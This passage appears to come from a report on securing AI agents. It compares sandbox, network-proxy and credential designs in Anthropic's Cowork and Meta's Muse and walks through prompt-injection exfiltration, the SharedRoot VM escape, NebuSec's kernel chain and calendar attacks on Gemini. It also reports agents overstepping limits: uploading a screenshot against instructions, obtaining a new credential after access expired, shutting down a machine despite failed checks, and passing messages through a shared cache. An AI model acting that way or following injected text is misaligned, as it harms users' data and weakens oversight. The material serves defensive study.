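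The company deliberately kept the four inner mechanisms minimal, and an outside analysis, Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, also found little to them after examining the VM's disk image and logs. The main service ran as root with the usual Linux hardening options switched off, and the VM had no firewall rules of its own. Each session did get a separate account and a freshly formatted disk. Pluto concluded that the sandbox relied on its outer boundary for isolation. This design is reasonable only if the outer boundary is secure, because an attacker who becomes root inside the VM will meet almost no further resistance there.

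The design also had a practical flaw, because the agent couldn't start if the VM failed to start, so Cowork couldn't help the user work out what was wrong.

### The second design: only code in the VM

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes a design that splits the agent into two parts. Anthropic was moving customers to this design by June 2026. The table shows where each part has run, including in the cloud sessions that followed.

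| Part | First design | Second design | Cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Local VM | The user's computer | Anthropic's servers |
| Shell commands and code the model writes | Local VM | Local VM | Anthropic's servers |
| Access to connected folders | Shared into the VM | A file tool on the computer; also shared into the VM | Through the desktop app |
| Local MCP servers | Mostly the local VM | The user's computer | The user's computer, through the desktop app |

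With the agent loop on the host, Claude can keep reading files and fetching web pages when the VM is down. Only shell commands and code fail, with the message "workspace unavailable". Moving the MCP servers out of the VM also solved several problems: VM updates had been breaking them, administrators had found them hard to audit, and servers that needed a local database had to run on the host anyway.

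Anthropic judges that the change weakened security only minimally, because the VM still confines the code that the agent runs. That is fair for code, since a script written by the model could do almost anything, while the file tool offers only a few fixed operations. But when Ana's agent reads an invoice with the file tool, only the tool's own path check now keeps the request from reaching the rest of the disk. If the check mishandles a link, the tool opens a file on the real computer, whereas in the first design the same mistake would have happened inside the VM.

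The downside is larger for local MCP servers, which run as ordinary programs under the user's account. Anthropic treats them like any other software someone chooses to install. An administrator can disable them on managed computers, but Ana has to decide for herself whether to install them, and the VM will not protect her if she installs an unsafe one.

When a user attaches a folder, Cowork makes all of it available inside the VM, and changes made there go straight to the files on disk. Cowork places single attached files in a read-only area instead. According to Anthropic, the government edition still uses this split design.

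### Cloud sessions

In July 2026 Anthropic began running Cowork sessions in the cloud by default. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* describes this as a beta for Max subscribers, who could still choose to run tasks locally. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, all new tasks on individual plans have run in the cloud since 6 October, and users can't switch back. Tasks that began on a computer before then can finish there, and some companies with existing desktop installations can still use local sessions.

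Anthropic's servers create a separate sandbox for each cloud session and destroy it when the session ends. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says these sandboxes share no state and cannot reach private network addresses or Anthropic's internal systems. When the agent needs one of Ana's invoices, it requests the file through the desktop app on her computer, and the app checks that the folder is connected. The service then fetches a copy of only that file.

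Work continues after she closes the laptop. Her local files are also safer, as with any cloud agent, because her disk isn't permanently shared with the environment that runs the code.

In exchange, more of her data leaves the computer. In the earlier designs, the model already ran on Anthropic's servers, so any invoice text it read went there. Now the servers also hold whole copies of the files and do the intermediate work on them, such as extracting amounts from a PDF. Deleting a session deletes the copies that Claude fetched for it.

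Cloud sessions must also protect customers from each other, whereas a sandbox on Ana's own Mac only had to protect Ana. Anthropic says that it ties every stored record to one account and organisation, but outsiders are less able to check this. Pluto could open the local VM's disk image and read how Anthropic had configured it, which isn't possible with a sandbox in someone else's data centre.

Anthropic directs individuals who still want their tasks to stay on the computer to Claude Code, which runs shell commands directly on the computer, with at most a process sandbox to contain them. People who switch from Cowork to keep their files local therefore lose the isolation of its VM.

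Like any sandbox, all three designs let the agent use whatever access its owner has granted, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* acknowledges.

### Computer use

With *computer use*, the agent looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic added it to Cowork in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Put Claude to work on your computer*, 2026). Computer use lets Claude use programs that have no connector, such as an old accounting package.

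Cowork's VM cannot contain this feature, because the feature operates programs outside the VM. The VM runs its own Linux system without Ana's applications or signed-in accounts, so an agent confined to it could not use them. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* therefore warns that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. There is also no sandbox when the agent loop runs in the cloud, because it operates the screen through the desktop app.

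Anthropic uses permissions in place of a sandbox. Claude must get the user's approval before using each application. The software blocks some kinds of application by default, including trading and cryptocurrency apps, and users can block others. Claude tries connectors first, then a browser, and uses the screen only when neither works.

Restricting an agent to approved applications is much less reliable than isolating it on a separate machine, because desktop programs often open one another. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop the link from opening. Screenshots can also expose private information, since they include anything visible in the approved applications, such as a client's medical reason for paying late.

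A browser raises the same difficulty. Cowork can use one built into the desktop app or, with an extension, the owner's Chrome. Pluto Security found that in Chrome the agent's tabs are in a separate group but use the owner's profile and cookies. The grouping helps the owner see what the agent is doing but doesn't keep the agent out of websites where the owner is signed in.

Anthropic advises against using the feature with banking, healthcare or government apps. If Ana's accounting program can export a file to the invoice folder, exporting it is safer than letting the agent operate the program.

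### Accomplish AI's escape to the Mac

On 23 July 2026, researchers at the security company Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, a way to escape Cowork's local VM. They connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. The agent then read and changed files across the Mac, and no permission prompt appeared.

The escape depended on two weaknesses. One was a flaw in the Linux kernel inside the VM, which let an ordinary session user become root. According to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*, Linux developers fixed the flaw in mid-June, but the kernel in the researchers' VM lacked the fix. A Mac owner could easily miss this, since the kernel comes with Cowork and macOS updates don't replace it.

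The other, more harmful weakness was that the VM had a writable share of the host's whole file system, which Anthropic intended only guest root to reach, as The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains. Anthropic had written that, in the first design, nothing on the host was visible apart from the workspace and settings folders. In the version that Accomplish AI tested, this was true only for ordinary accounts inside the VM.

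The researchers therefore broke the boundary between guest user and guest root. They didn't need to break Apple's hypervisor, because it passed file requests through a share that the software had set up. They could reach everything the logged-in Mac user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. Based on the reported evidence, they did not gain any macOS privileges beyond that user's.

Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 people were running local sessions on Macs and were exposed. No one has reported victims, and SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, found no confirmed use of the technique in real attacks. The researchers ran the test on their own Mac and typed the message themselves. An outsider would first have had to get hostile instructions to the agent, for example in an email or a document.

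Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no specific fix. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which removed the danger for users who accepted the default. Those who kept working locally had to harden the VM themselves, which is a lot to expect from people Anthropic had considered unable to judge a shell command. The classification is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own account of the design. Anthropic built the VM in case Claude one day misbehaved, and promised that Claude could then reach only the connected folder.

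Anthropic had a better argument in an earlier case. In March 2026 the security firm Armadin reported a way to run code inside Cowork's VM on Windows. Anthropic replied that this did not qualify as a vulnerability, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such an attacker can probably read the user's files without Cowork. The VM might still help the attacker hide, since security software on the host can't inspect what runs inside it.

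### Why sharing files weakens a VM

An agent needs access to some files to match invoices, so the host has to share something with the VM. SharedRoot shows that the safety of the host's other files depends on whether the host or the guest enforces the limits of that share. If the host shares the whole disk and relies on the guest to hide everything except the invoice folder, a flaw in the guest's kernel can expose the other files. Even root inside the VM can't reach those files through the share if the host offers only the invoice folder.

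Accomplish AI's main recommendation, reported in TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, is therefore to share only the folders that the user has connected, or at least to make the larger share read-only. With the narrower share, the researchers say, "even a full guest-root has nothing to land on". A read-only share protects less, because an attacker could still copy an SSH key from it.

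It isn't clear whether Anthropic has narrowed the share. Its guide for government customers says that shell commands in the VM cannot work on the user's other files. But an ordinary account in the VM already had this restriction before the escape, so the guide doesn't show what root could reach.

Even a well-limited shared folder can also allow harm outside the VM, because programs on the host will later open what the agent wrote. Ana might open a spreadsheet that the agent has altered, or a script in the folder might run the next time she uses it. Anthropic describes such a case in Claude Code, where a command inside the process sandbox can change a file that the version control program Git runs automatically. If the user has exempted Git from the sandbox, that code then runs directly on the host, even though every component has followed its rules.

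Giving an agent a copy of a file is safer than sharing the original. If a cloud session fetches a copy of one invoice and a script corrupts it, the original stays intact until the agent writes a new version back to the folder. At that step, Ana would benefit from comparing the new version with the old file or having a backup.

### Muse's two domains

Meta divides the system inside each Muse user's cloud VM into two security domains. One is the agent's container, which Sheasha calls the runtime cell. The other is the VM's main system, which Sheasha calls the host. (The physical server that runs many users' VMs is a third thing, outside both.)

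The runtime cell holds the agent loop, the user's workspace and every tool the agent runs. It has its own file system and network interface. Several restrictions limit what an attacker could do from the cell. A program that becomes root there has only the powers of an unprivileged user on the host, and it can't inspect other programs' memory through the usual debugging interface or reconfigure the network. The system call filter blocks some functions altogether, including io_uring, a fast input and output interface.

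Meta runs the protective services on the host side. They include classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, the store of real credentials, and the Sentinel, which controls what may leave the machine.

This arrangement is stronger than the one Pluto found inside Cowork's VM, where few barriers kept the agent's programs from gaining root access. But a container shares its host's kernel, so the runtime cell and the services that guard it are separate domains on the same Linux kernel, which is part of the trusted computing base of both.

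### NebuSec's chain against Muse

In November 2026 NebuSec demonstrated an attack on Meta's Muse assistant that involved a failure of that kernel. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that Muse only had to open a malicious web page during a task for the attack to begin. The Egyptian news outlet El Balad gives a fuller account in *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز* ("A serious flaw in the Meta Muse assistant").

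In the first part of the test, the page could read and change the user's chat history and Muse's stored memories, then send them to an outside server. No approval prompt appeared. The researchers apparently hadn't left the runtime cell at this stage. The cell keeps the agent away from credentials, but the agent needs its own conversations and memories to work, so a program that takes over the agent's tools may be able to reach them without leaving the cell.

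NebuSec then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser, which the agent also uses to produce PDF files, with a flaw in the Linux kernel to gain full control of the user's cloud machine. The boundary between the runtime cell and the host services therefore no longer protected the credential store or the Sentinel. Even correct Sentinel rules would not have helped, because the researchers controlled the system that ran them.

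NebuSec did not get past the hypervisor to the physical server or any other user's machine, and the test involved no real victims. A real attack would still have caused the VM's owner a severe loss, because Muse's VM holds the login tokens for every service the owner has connected.

NebuSec reported the flaws privately, and Meta's developers fixed them before the details were published. As of El Balad's report, Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes or said whether anyone had used the flaws against real users. Meta responded more directly than Anthropic had in July by fixing the flaws themselves. But fixing one kernel flaw still leaves the sandbox and the controls that enforce it on the same kernel, and kernel flaws can go unnoticed for years, as GhostLock did in Linux for fifteen.

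Accomplish AI and NebuSec both got root through a kernel flaw but did not get past the hypervisor. They could take whatever the vendor had made accessible to that root account, which was a share of the Mac's disk in Cowork and the owner's credentials in Muse. Cowork's cloud sessions keep the login tokens for connectors on other servers, outside the sandbox, so a similar takeover there should yield only session tokens that expire within hours. Meta's arrangement limits the damage in another way, because an attacker who breaks into one VM finds one person's credentials instead of a central store of everyone's. In either product, though, an attacker who controls the agent may not need to steal a token during the session, because the agent can already use it to send email.

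## Network access and credentials

Ana's agent has to connect to the model, her email provider and often the web. An attacker can use any of those connections to send out copies of her invoices without exploiting a kernel flaw, even when the sandbox works as designed.

Data can leak this way without an attacker. Microsoft describes a test of its Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses faults in cloud systems. The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free public text-recognition service it found on the internet. The network allowed the upload even though the agent's prompt forbade it. The screenshot was a test image, but a customer's screenshot would have gone to a company that nobody had vetted.

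### How an egress proxy decides

The usual way to control outgoing traffic is to route all of it through a program called a *proxy*. Suppose one of Ana's clients pays in dollars, and a script in the agent's sandbox needs today's exchange rate.

1. The script tries to connect to a currency site. The sandbox has no other route to the internet, so the connection goes to the proxy.
2. The proxy reads the name of the destination. An encrypted web connection normally begins with a message that states the site's name, and Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, which explains how Claude Code's sandbox works, describes a filter that reads it there.
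3. The proxy compares the name with an allowlist.
4. If the site is on the list, the proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions. If not, it refuses, and the script gets an error.

In Cowork's cloud sessions, the proxy is outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't reconfigure or bypass it. The sandbox also can't reach cloud metadata addresses, where a program on a rented server can often get the server's credentials. Local sessions need two filters, because scripts run in the VM while the agent loop fetches web pages from the host. According to Anthropic, the VM filters its own traffic, and the desktop app applies the organisation's network settings to the rest. If one filter were looser, the agent could end up using that route, much as the programming agents used a shell after their file tool had blocked them.

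Anthropic gives developers the example of a malicious file that instructs an agent to send customer data to an external server. It notes that network controls can block the request entirely, which is true if the server is not on the allowlist. But a simple proxy checks nothing after step 4, so it can detect which site the script connects to, but not which account the script uses there or what it uploads.

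### Files that left through Anthropic's own address

Two days after Cowork launched in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. It describes a test in which a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and then gives Claude a Word file from the internet. The file looks like a *skill*, a set of reusable instructions for the agent, but it also contains text too small and pale for a reader to notice.

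The hidden text told Claude to upload the largest file it could find to Anthropic's own file storage service. It also supplied the attacker's *API key* for the upload, a secret string that tells a service which account a request belongs to. Claude uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers. The attacker could then open the file in their own Anthropic account and ask Claude questions about it. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

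Cowork's proxy blocked almost every site, but it had to allow `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its allowlist, without checking whose API key the request carried.

PromptArmor ran this test on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a second test, a malicious integration guide led the stronger Opus 4.5 to send out customer records by the same route. These demonstrations don't measure how often the attack succeeds, but they show that the leak didn't depend on using a weak model.

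Anthropic later discussed the case under the heading "Risk we missed", but according to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic had also advised Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that this advice was unfair to people who don't program. In this case, the suspicious action was a command sent to Anthropic itself.

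### The repair and its limits

According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic first promised to update the VM. It later described its fix, a second proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and inspects each request. Each Cowork session's VM receives its own token when the session starts. The new proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects those made with someone else's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent, which could have opened another route for data exfiltration.

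Anthropic put this proxy inside the VM because its servers could not have made the same check. They cannot distinguish a request sent from Cowork with an attacker's key from any other customer's request. Only a check inside the VM can establish that the request came from Ana's session and should therefore carry that session's token.

Because the proxy runs inside the VM, a program that gains root access there could presumably switch it off or bypass it. Accomplish AI's researchers gained that access six months later. The fix protects well against an agent misled by a document, but much less well against one that has also exploited the VM's kernel.

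It also covers only one address. The table shows what would happen to four attempts to send out one of Ana's invoices, assuming her agent is also allowed to use a code-sharing site and her email.

| Where the invoice goes | Proxy checks only the site's name | Proxy also checks the token on requests to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A site that is not on the allowlist | Refused | Refused |
| A stranger's account at Anthropic | Passes | Refused |
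| A stranger's account on the code-sharing site | Passes | Passes |
| A stranger's inbox, through Ana's email connector | Passes | Passes |

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a list of safe destinations. Allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach through it, including uploads, public posts and messages to other users. Microsoft reached a similar view from its own work. Its agents need GitHub, Azure and software registries to do their jobs, and those are often where an attacker would want them to send a stolen credential.

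Even a service that seems to offer only downloads can carry messages. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), discusses AI agents in sandboxes that were isolated from one another but shared a cache of software packages. The agents discovered they could leave instructions for one another in the cache, and these instructions changed what the receiving agents did.

An administrator can respond by allowing fewer domains, and Enterprise organisations get no network access in cloud sessions by default. Many tasks don't need network access. For example, Ana's agent can match invoices to payments without letting its scripts use the internet, and she could type in the exchange rate herself.

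### How Muse's Sentinel decides

Meta's Sentinel checks more than the destination when Muse proposes a network request or an action through a connector. It then allows the request or action, blocks it or asks the user to approve it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

According to Liu and colleagues, the decision depends partly on what the requesting program has already read, a technique called *taint tracking*. Suppose Ana used Muse, and the agent started a small program to look up the exchange rate. The program starts out clean, so if its request also fits a narrow policy for harmless traffic, the Sentinel lets it through without a prompt.

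Now suppose the program first opens an invoice to find out which currency it needs. The kernel of Muse's VM tracks each tool process, and the process becomes tainted once it reads Ana's data. The same request to the currency site then no longer qualifies for automatic approval, and Ana gets a prompt unless she has already given a permission that covers it. The prompt goes straight to her Muse app rather than through the conversation, so the agent can't reword it or answer it for her.

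A rule like this would have interrupted the Cowork leak. The process that uploaded the loan estimate had to read it first, so the upload would have needed approval even though the address was on the list. Because the rule doesn't depend on why the agent sends something, it would also catch a mistake such as the uploaded screenshot, provided the system counted the image as user data.

Meta's Rule of Two applies to a whole session, so a personal agent that has read its owner's mail would spend most of its time restricted. Tracking each process separately lets the agent keep fetching public information without permission prompts while other processes handle private files.

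### What taint tracking misses

The kernel can track what programs in the VM read, but the model runs outside the VM. Sheasha explains that Muse sends a limited amount of data out to the model. For example, one program might read an invoice and return the text to the agent loop. The model might then write the client's name into a web address, which a second program requests. A tracker that checked only file access would count the second program as clean because it hasn't opened any of Ana's files, even though its request contains private data.

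Developers could close this gap by treating everything the model writes as tainted once private data enters its context. But a personal agent has nearly always seen some private data, so nearly every request would need approval. The narrow policy is a sensible compromise because it limits where even an untainted process can send anything without approval.

A taint mark also records only that a process has read private data, not whether the recipient is the right one. Ana's payment reminders always contain private data, so the process would be tainted whether it was sending a reminder to a client or a copy of the invoice to a thief. The Sentinel can stop both messages and ask her, but she still has to notice the wrong address. Once she approves a message and the data leaves, the tracker can't follow what the receiving service does with it.

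The Sentinel can also have ordinary bugs, like any enforced control. Fadilpašić reports that NebuSec got data past it through a weakness in how it handled outgoing requests.

### Where the secrets are kept

A *credential* is anything that proves to a service that a request is authorised, such as a password, an API key or the access token that a service issues after someone signs in. If an attacker gets a copy, they can often use it from their own computer, long after the agent's session has ended.

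Software has traditionally left credentials in places where any program running under the same account can read them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates a credential store called Corvic Security Vault, using probes that search for credentials in environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts), 12 well-known file locations, folders where servers mount secrets, and the metadata addresses of two cloud providers. A script written by a model could search all of these in seconds.

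The main agent designs therefore keep the real secret away from the code that the agent runs.

| Design | Where the real secret is | What the agent's code gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork, local VM | The host computer's keychain | A token for one session, with narrower rights |
| Cowork, cloud session | Anthropic's servers, outside the sandbox | Session tokens that expire within hours |
| Muse | The host side of the owner's VM | A surrogate credential |
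| Azure SRE Agent | Outside the agent's VM | A handle that works once |

In a local Cowork session, Anthropic can revoke the VM's token without signing Ana out. In a cloud session, when the model requests a search of her inbox, a server outside the sandbox calls her email provider with her email token and returns the results, so the sandbox doesn't contact the provider itself.

Muse's agent takes part in the exchange with the outside service, but it puts the surrogate in its request. After the Sentinel approves, the surrogate is swapped for the real credential at the network boundary. If a thief copied the surrogate, the email provider wouldn't recognise it.

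Swapping in the real token is safe only if the software checks where the request is going. If it added the token to any outgoing request, a hijacked agent could send the token to an attacker's site. Corvic's vault is designed to add a credential only to requests for the host that the connector has declared. The paper's tests include calls to echo services, which send back whatever they receive, so a credential added to the wrong request would appear in the reply.

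Microsoft restricts the exchange further. Programs in its agent's VM ask for credentials in the usual way and receive an opaque *handle*. Each handle works for a single tool call, at one destination, for one operation, and then expires. A handle for saving code to one repository can't be used for another, even if both are on GitHub, so the design also addresses the weakness of domain allowlists. Microsoft developed its current approach after failures in testing. In one of them, an agent whose access had expired obtained a new credential for itself.

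Many websites offer no tokens to outside programs, so the agent has to sign in through a browser with a password. In Muse, a sub-agent operates the browser using a structured text description of each page. The system pauses this sub-agent while filling in the sign-in form with a saved credential, and the model never sees the password. Here too, the software has to check the site before filling anything in, because otherwise a fake sign-in page could collect the password.

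### When the protected store leaks

When secrets are kept in a separate store, their security depends heavily on the software in front of it. According to eWEEK, access tokens on Meta's test machines were exposed because an authentication check trusted any request with a certain header, which only a proxy on the same machine was supposed to add. After engineers moved the system and added a second proxy layer, requests from outside carried the same header.

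Meta shut down the service and stopped trusting requests just because they seemed to come from the same machine. It hasn't disclosed what the exposed tokens could do or whether it revoked them.

Secrets also reach agents as ordinary text. An inbox contains password reset links and one-time passcodes, and an agent that can read them may get into accounts its owner never connected. Muse has a filter that removes passcodes from emails, but one researcher received $90,000 for showing that specially formatted text could get past it. Meta has fixed the weakness. Filtering is still much harder than protecting a token whose value and location are known, because a filter has to recognise a secret to remove it.

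Microsoft's agent found a customer's credential in a code repository, quoted it in a report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. This left the credential in two more places that nobody would think to check when replacing it. Microsoft is testing a filter that would remove such secrets from tool results before the model receives them.

### Misuse of a signed-in account

Hiding a credential prevents its theft, but the agent can still use the account. If instructions in a malicious email lead Ana's agent to forward her bank details, the agent can do so through an ordinary "send email" request. The server adds the correct token, and the provider sends the message from Ana's address because the request is valid, even though Ana didn't intend it.

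Browsers have the same problem. After someone signs in, the website stores a cookie in the browser and uses it to recognise later requests without asking for the password again. The Muse prompt that Liu and colleagues read describes a browser that keeps cookies and open tabs between tasks. Ana wouldn't have to sign in to her accounting site every morning, but any later task could begin with the agent already signed in, including one that involves reading a stranger's web page.

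Misuse doesn't require an attacker either. Microsoft instructed an agent to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. A logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway. The agent had permission to shut down machines and used it at the wrong time, without stealing a credential or getting around the network rules.

NVIDIA argues that a narrowly scoped credential limits the harm, but that keeping the raw credential out of the agent's reach is a stronger boundary. That seems right for theft, but scope matters more for misuse, because a hijacked agent can do everything its token allows even if the token is hidden from it. If the token permits only reading the calendar, the worst the agent can do to the calendar is disclose it. Both protections matter for Ana, but she has much more control over scope. The vendor decides where to store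 her email token, but she can often choose whether to grant read or write access, and she can sign out of accounts the agent doesn't need.

Services could help if they knew when an agent was acting. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate program that signs the agent's requests with a key protected by a security chip on the user's computer. The program runs outside the agent's sandbox and signs only for processes it started. In the cloud, each credential lasts for one task. If a task moves there from Ana's laptop, the cloud agent gets a new credential and the original key stays on the laptop.

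For services that support it, the proposal identifies the agent as a party acting for Ana rather than as Ana herself. An email provider could then set stricter limits for the agent than for her, for instance by refusing to let it change the account's recovery address. If a service supports none of the necessary standards, the program can get an ordinary token through an intermediary and keep the token away from the model. In that case, an email provider presumably couldn't tell Ana's agent from Ana.

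## Email and calendar access

A stranger can get hostile text into Ana's inbox just by sending an email, whereas getting it into her invoice folder requires persuading her to save a file there. Her agent needs the inbox to find payments and the calendar to record due dates, but email providers don't let her limit the agent to the messages the task involves.

### How these accounts differ from files

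*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hostile content works only if the agent is likely to read it. Ana's agent will open almost any message that seems to be about an unpaid invoice, so an attacker can put hostile content in such a message. A calendar invitation can also reach the agent because, depending on Ana's settings, a stranger's event can appear on her calendar before she responds to it.

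The inbox also receives password resets for other accounts, and a bug at Instagram shows how much access a reset can give. Meta told affected users that, between 17 April and 31 May 2026, outsiders may have been able to start a password reset and enter their accounts, and possibly linked Facebook or Threads accounts. The fault was in Meta's recovery system, but an attacker whose instructions reach an agent that reads reset emails may be able to enter accounts without such a bug.

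Actions in these accounts also affect other people. If the agent sends a stern reminder to a client who has already paid, Ana can't undo it the way she could restore a damaged file from a backup. Jin and colleagues distinguish threats to an agent from threats through it. Email makes the second kind easy, because a hijacked agent can send clients a fraudulent payment request from Ana's real address, which they have good reason to trust.

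### One-time codes and Muse's filter

One-time codes usually expire within minutes, but that gives little protection if the attacker chooses when the code is sent. The attacker can start signing in to Ana's account, wait for the website to email her a code, and have the hijacked agent pass it on.

Muse's passcode filter is meant to prevent this. eWEEK reported that a formatting trick once got past the filter, but did not mention any theft of users' codes.

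The filter can miss a code that an email program displays normally if the underlying text is arranged in a way the filter doesn't recognise. It can't remove every short number, because a six-digit code looks just like an invoice number, and Ana's agent needs those. A vendor could withhold whole messages that appear to be about signing in, but this would also hide some ordinary account notices. A more reliable option is for Ana to switch her important accounts to passkeys or an authenticator app, so that sign-in codes never reach her inbox, though reset links may still arrive there.

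### What Google and Microsoft let an agent do with email

When Ana connects her email, the provider asks her to approve a list of permissions, which Google calls *scopes*. The provider then enforces those permissions. The table is based on the current lists from Google and Microsoft.

| What Ana might want to allow | Gmail | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| See senders and subjects, but not message text | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` |
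| Read all mail, but change nothing | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Write drafts, but not send | Not available: `gmail.compose` allows both | `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also allows editing and deleting |
| Send, but not read | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |
| Move mail to the trash, but not delete it for good | `gmail.modify`, which also allows sending | Not available separately |
| Read only some messages | Not available | Not available |

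The last row matters most for an agent. Ana can't limit her agent to mail from clients, messages under one label or the past three months. In a company, an administrator can restrict an Outlook app to certain mailboxes, but the app can then read everything in them. In SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents and lists, an administrator can give an app access to selected list items only, but Microsoft's mail permissions have no equivalent.

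A few of Google's add-on permissions work only while the add-on is running or the user is interacting with it. These would suit an assistant that helps Ana with an email she has open, but not an agent that searches for payments overnight.

Google classifies permission to read mail as "restricted", its strictest category, and permission to send mail as "sensitive", the next one down. This ranking makes sense for an app that might leak a whole mailbox. But with an agent, sending deserves at least as much caution as reading, because the agent could send mail that leaks data or harms other people.

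Some permissions allow more than their names suggest. An app with `Mail.ReadWrite` can currently change the text of emails that Ana has already received, including a client's account of what the two of them agreed. From 31 December, an app will need an administrator's consent to change sensitive parts of a message that isn't a draft (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Limits App Access to Sensitive Message Properties* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) points out that the old arrangement was an obvious problem for companies that must keep reliable records. Google's `gmail.settings.basic` covers mail filters, which keep working after a session has ended, so a hostile filter could hide a client's replies for months.

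The connector's developer also affects how narrow the access can be. According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, any program that uses the older standard mail protocols (IMAP, POP3 and SMTP) needs the broadest Gmail permission, which allows reading, sending and permanent deletion. An owner who installs a simple IMAP-based MCP server so that an agent can look up messages therefore also lets that server erase the mailbox. Newer connectors can also request more access than the user needs. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a thread on the forum of the automation tool n8n, a user who wanted read-only access could sign in only by accepting all the requested permissions. Another user explained that the tool's built-in sign-in added permissions to edit and send. The workaround was to set up a custom connection by hand, which few people like Ana would attempt.

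### Calendar permissions

Google's broadest calendar permission lets an app see, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access. Nylas, whose software connects apps to mail and calendar services, lists a single write permission each for Google and Microsoft that covers creating, changing and deleting events as well as answering invitations. An agent allowed to accept meetings for a user can therefore also delete them.

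Google offers some narrower calendar permissions. One shows only when the user is busy, and another limits the agent to secondary calendars that the app created. With both, Ana's agent could put due dates on its own "Invoices" calendar and avoid clashes with her meetings without reading event titles. Since strangers can write those titles, this would also keep hostile invitations away from the model. Google enforces both limits, so Ana can restrict her agent's calendar access much more tightly than its email access, provided the vendor's connector supports these permissions. However, the permissions don't appear to prevent the agent from inviting guests to events it creates.

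### An attack on the invoice task

Suppose Ana has given her agent full access to her email and calendar, and asks it to match this month's invoices. A thief has emailed her a PDF that looks like a client's proof of payment but also contains text telling the agent to find her bank correspondence and send it to the thief.

| What happens | Permission that makes it possible | Narrower permission that would stop it |
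|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the thief's email | Read mail from any sender | Read mail from known clients only |
| It opens the PDF | Read message text and attachments | See senders and subjects only |
| The model follows the hidden text and searches for letters from Ana's bank | Read the whole mailbox | Read messages with an "Invoices" label only |
| It tries to email the letters to the thief | Send to any address | Write drafts only, or send only to addresses on file |
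| It tries to create a calendar event with the thief as a guest and the account details in the description | Create events with guests | Create events without guests |
| It moves the thief's email to the trash | Change and delete mail | Read mail without changing it |

Ana can't get all of these narrower permissions from her provider. Neither Google nor Microsoft offers a permission that limits an agent to known senders, one label, particular recipients or events without guests. The connector, or other software between the model and the provider, has to enforce those limits.

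Restricting what the agent can read reduces its usefulness to Ana the most. If it sees only subject lines, it can't find out how much a client paid. Restricting what it can send affects her less, because it has few legitimate reasons to write to anyone. But she has to restrict email and calendar together, or the agent can send data through the calendar when email is blocked. Blocking deletion doesn't prevent the theft, but it preserves evidence of how it happened. It also protects against mistakes, such as OpenClaw's deletion of its owner's emails.

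### The 2025 attacks on Copilot and Gemini

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection classifier. The employee didn't have to open the email. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with confidential material and put some of that material into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. The page's security rules allowed requests to certain Microsoft services, one of which passed the data on to the attacker.

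Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. The researchers showed that the attack worked but did not publish a success rate. Copilot leaked data without sending an email, so a rule against sending email wouldn't have stopped it. Developers also have to treat anything the agent displays as a possible way for data to leak.

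Two months later, *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations. Instructions placed in an invitation took effect when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. The 14 scenarios included sending spam, deleting calendar events, starting a video call and operating a home's windows and boiler. The calendar only delivered the instructions, and the damage depended on what else was connected to Gemini.

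The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, based on their judgment of likelihood and impact. The figure is not the share of attacks that succeeded. After Google added defences, the researchers reassessed the remaining risk as very low to medium.

### Tests in 2026

In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported another way to attack Gemini through an invitation, despite those defences. When the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini created a new event and wrote a summary of the user's private meetings in its description. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read that event. Google has since fixed the flaw. The attack needed only permission to read and create events, which almost any scheduling assistant has. Requiring new events to be private, or requiring the user to approve them, would have stopped the leak.

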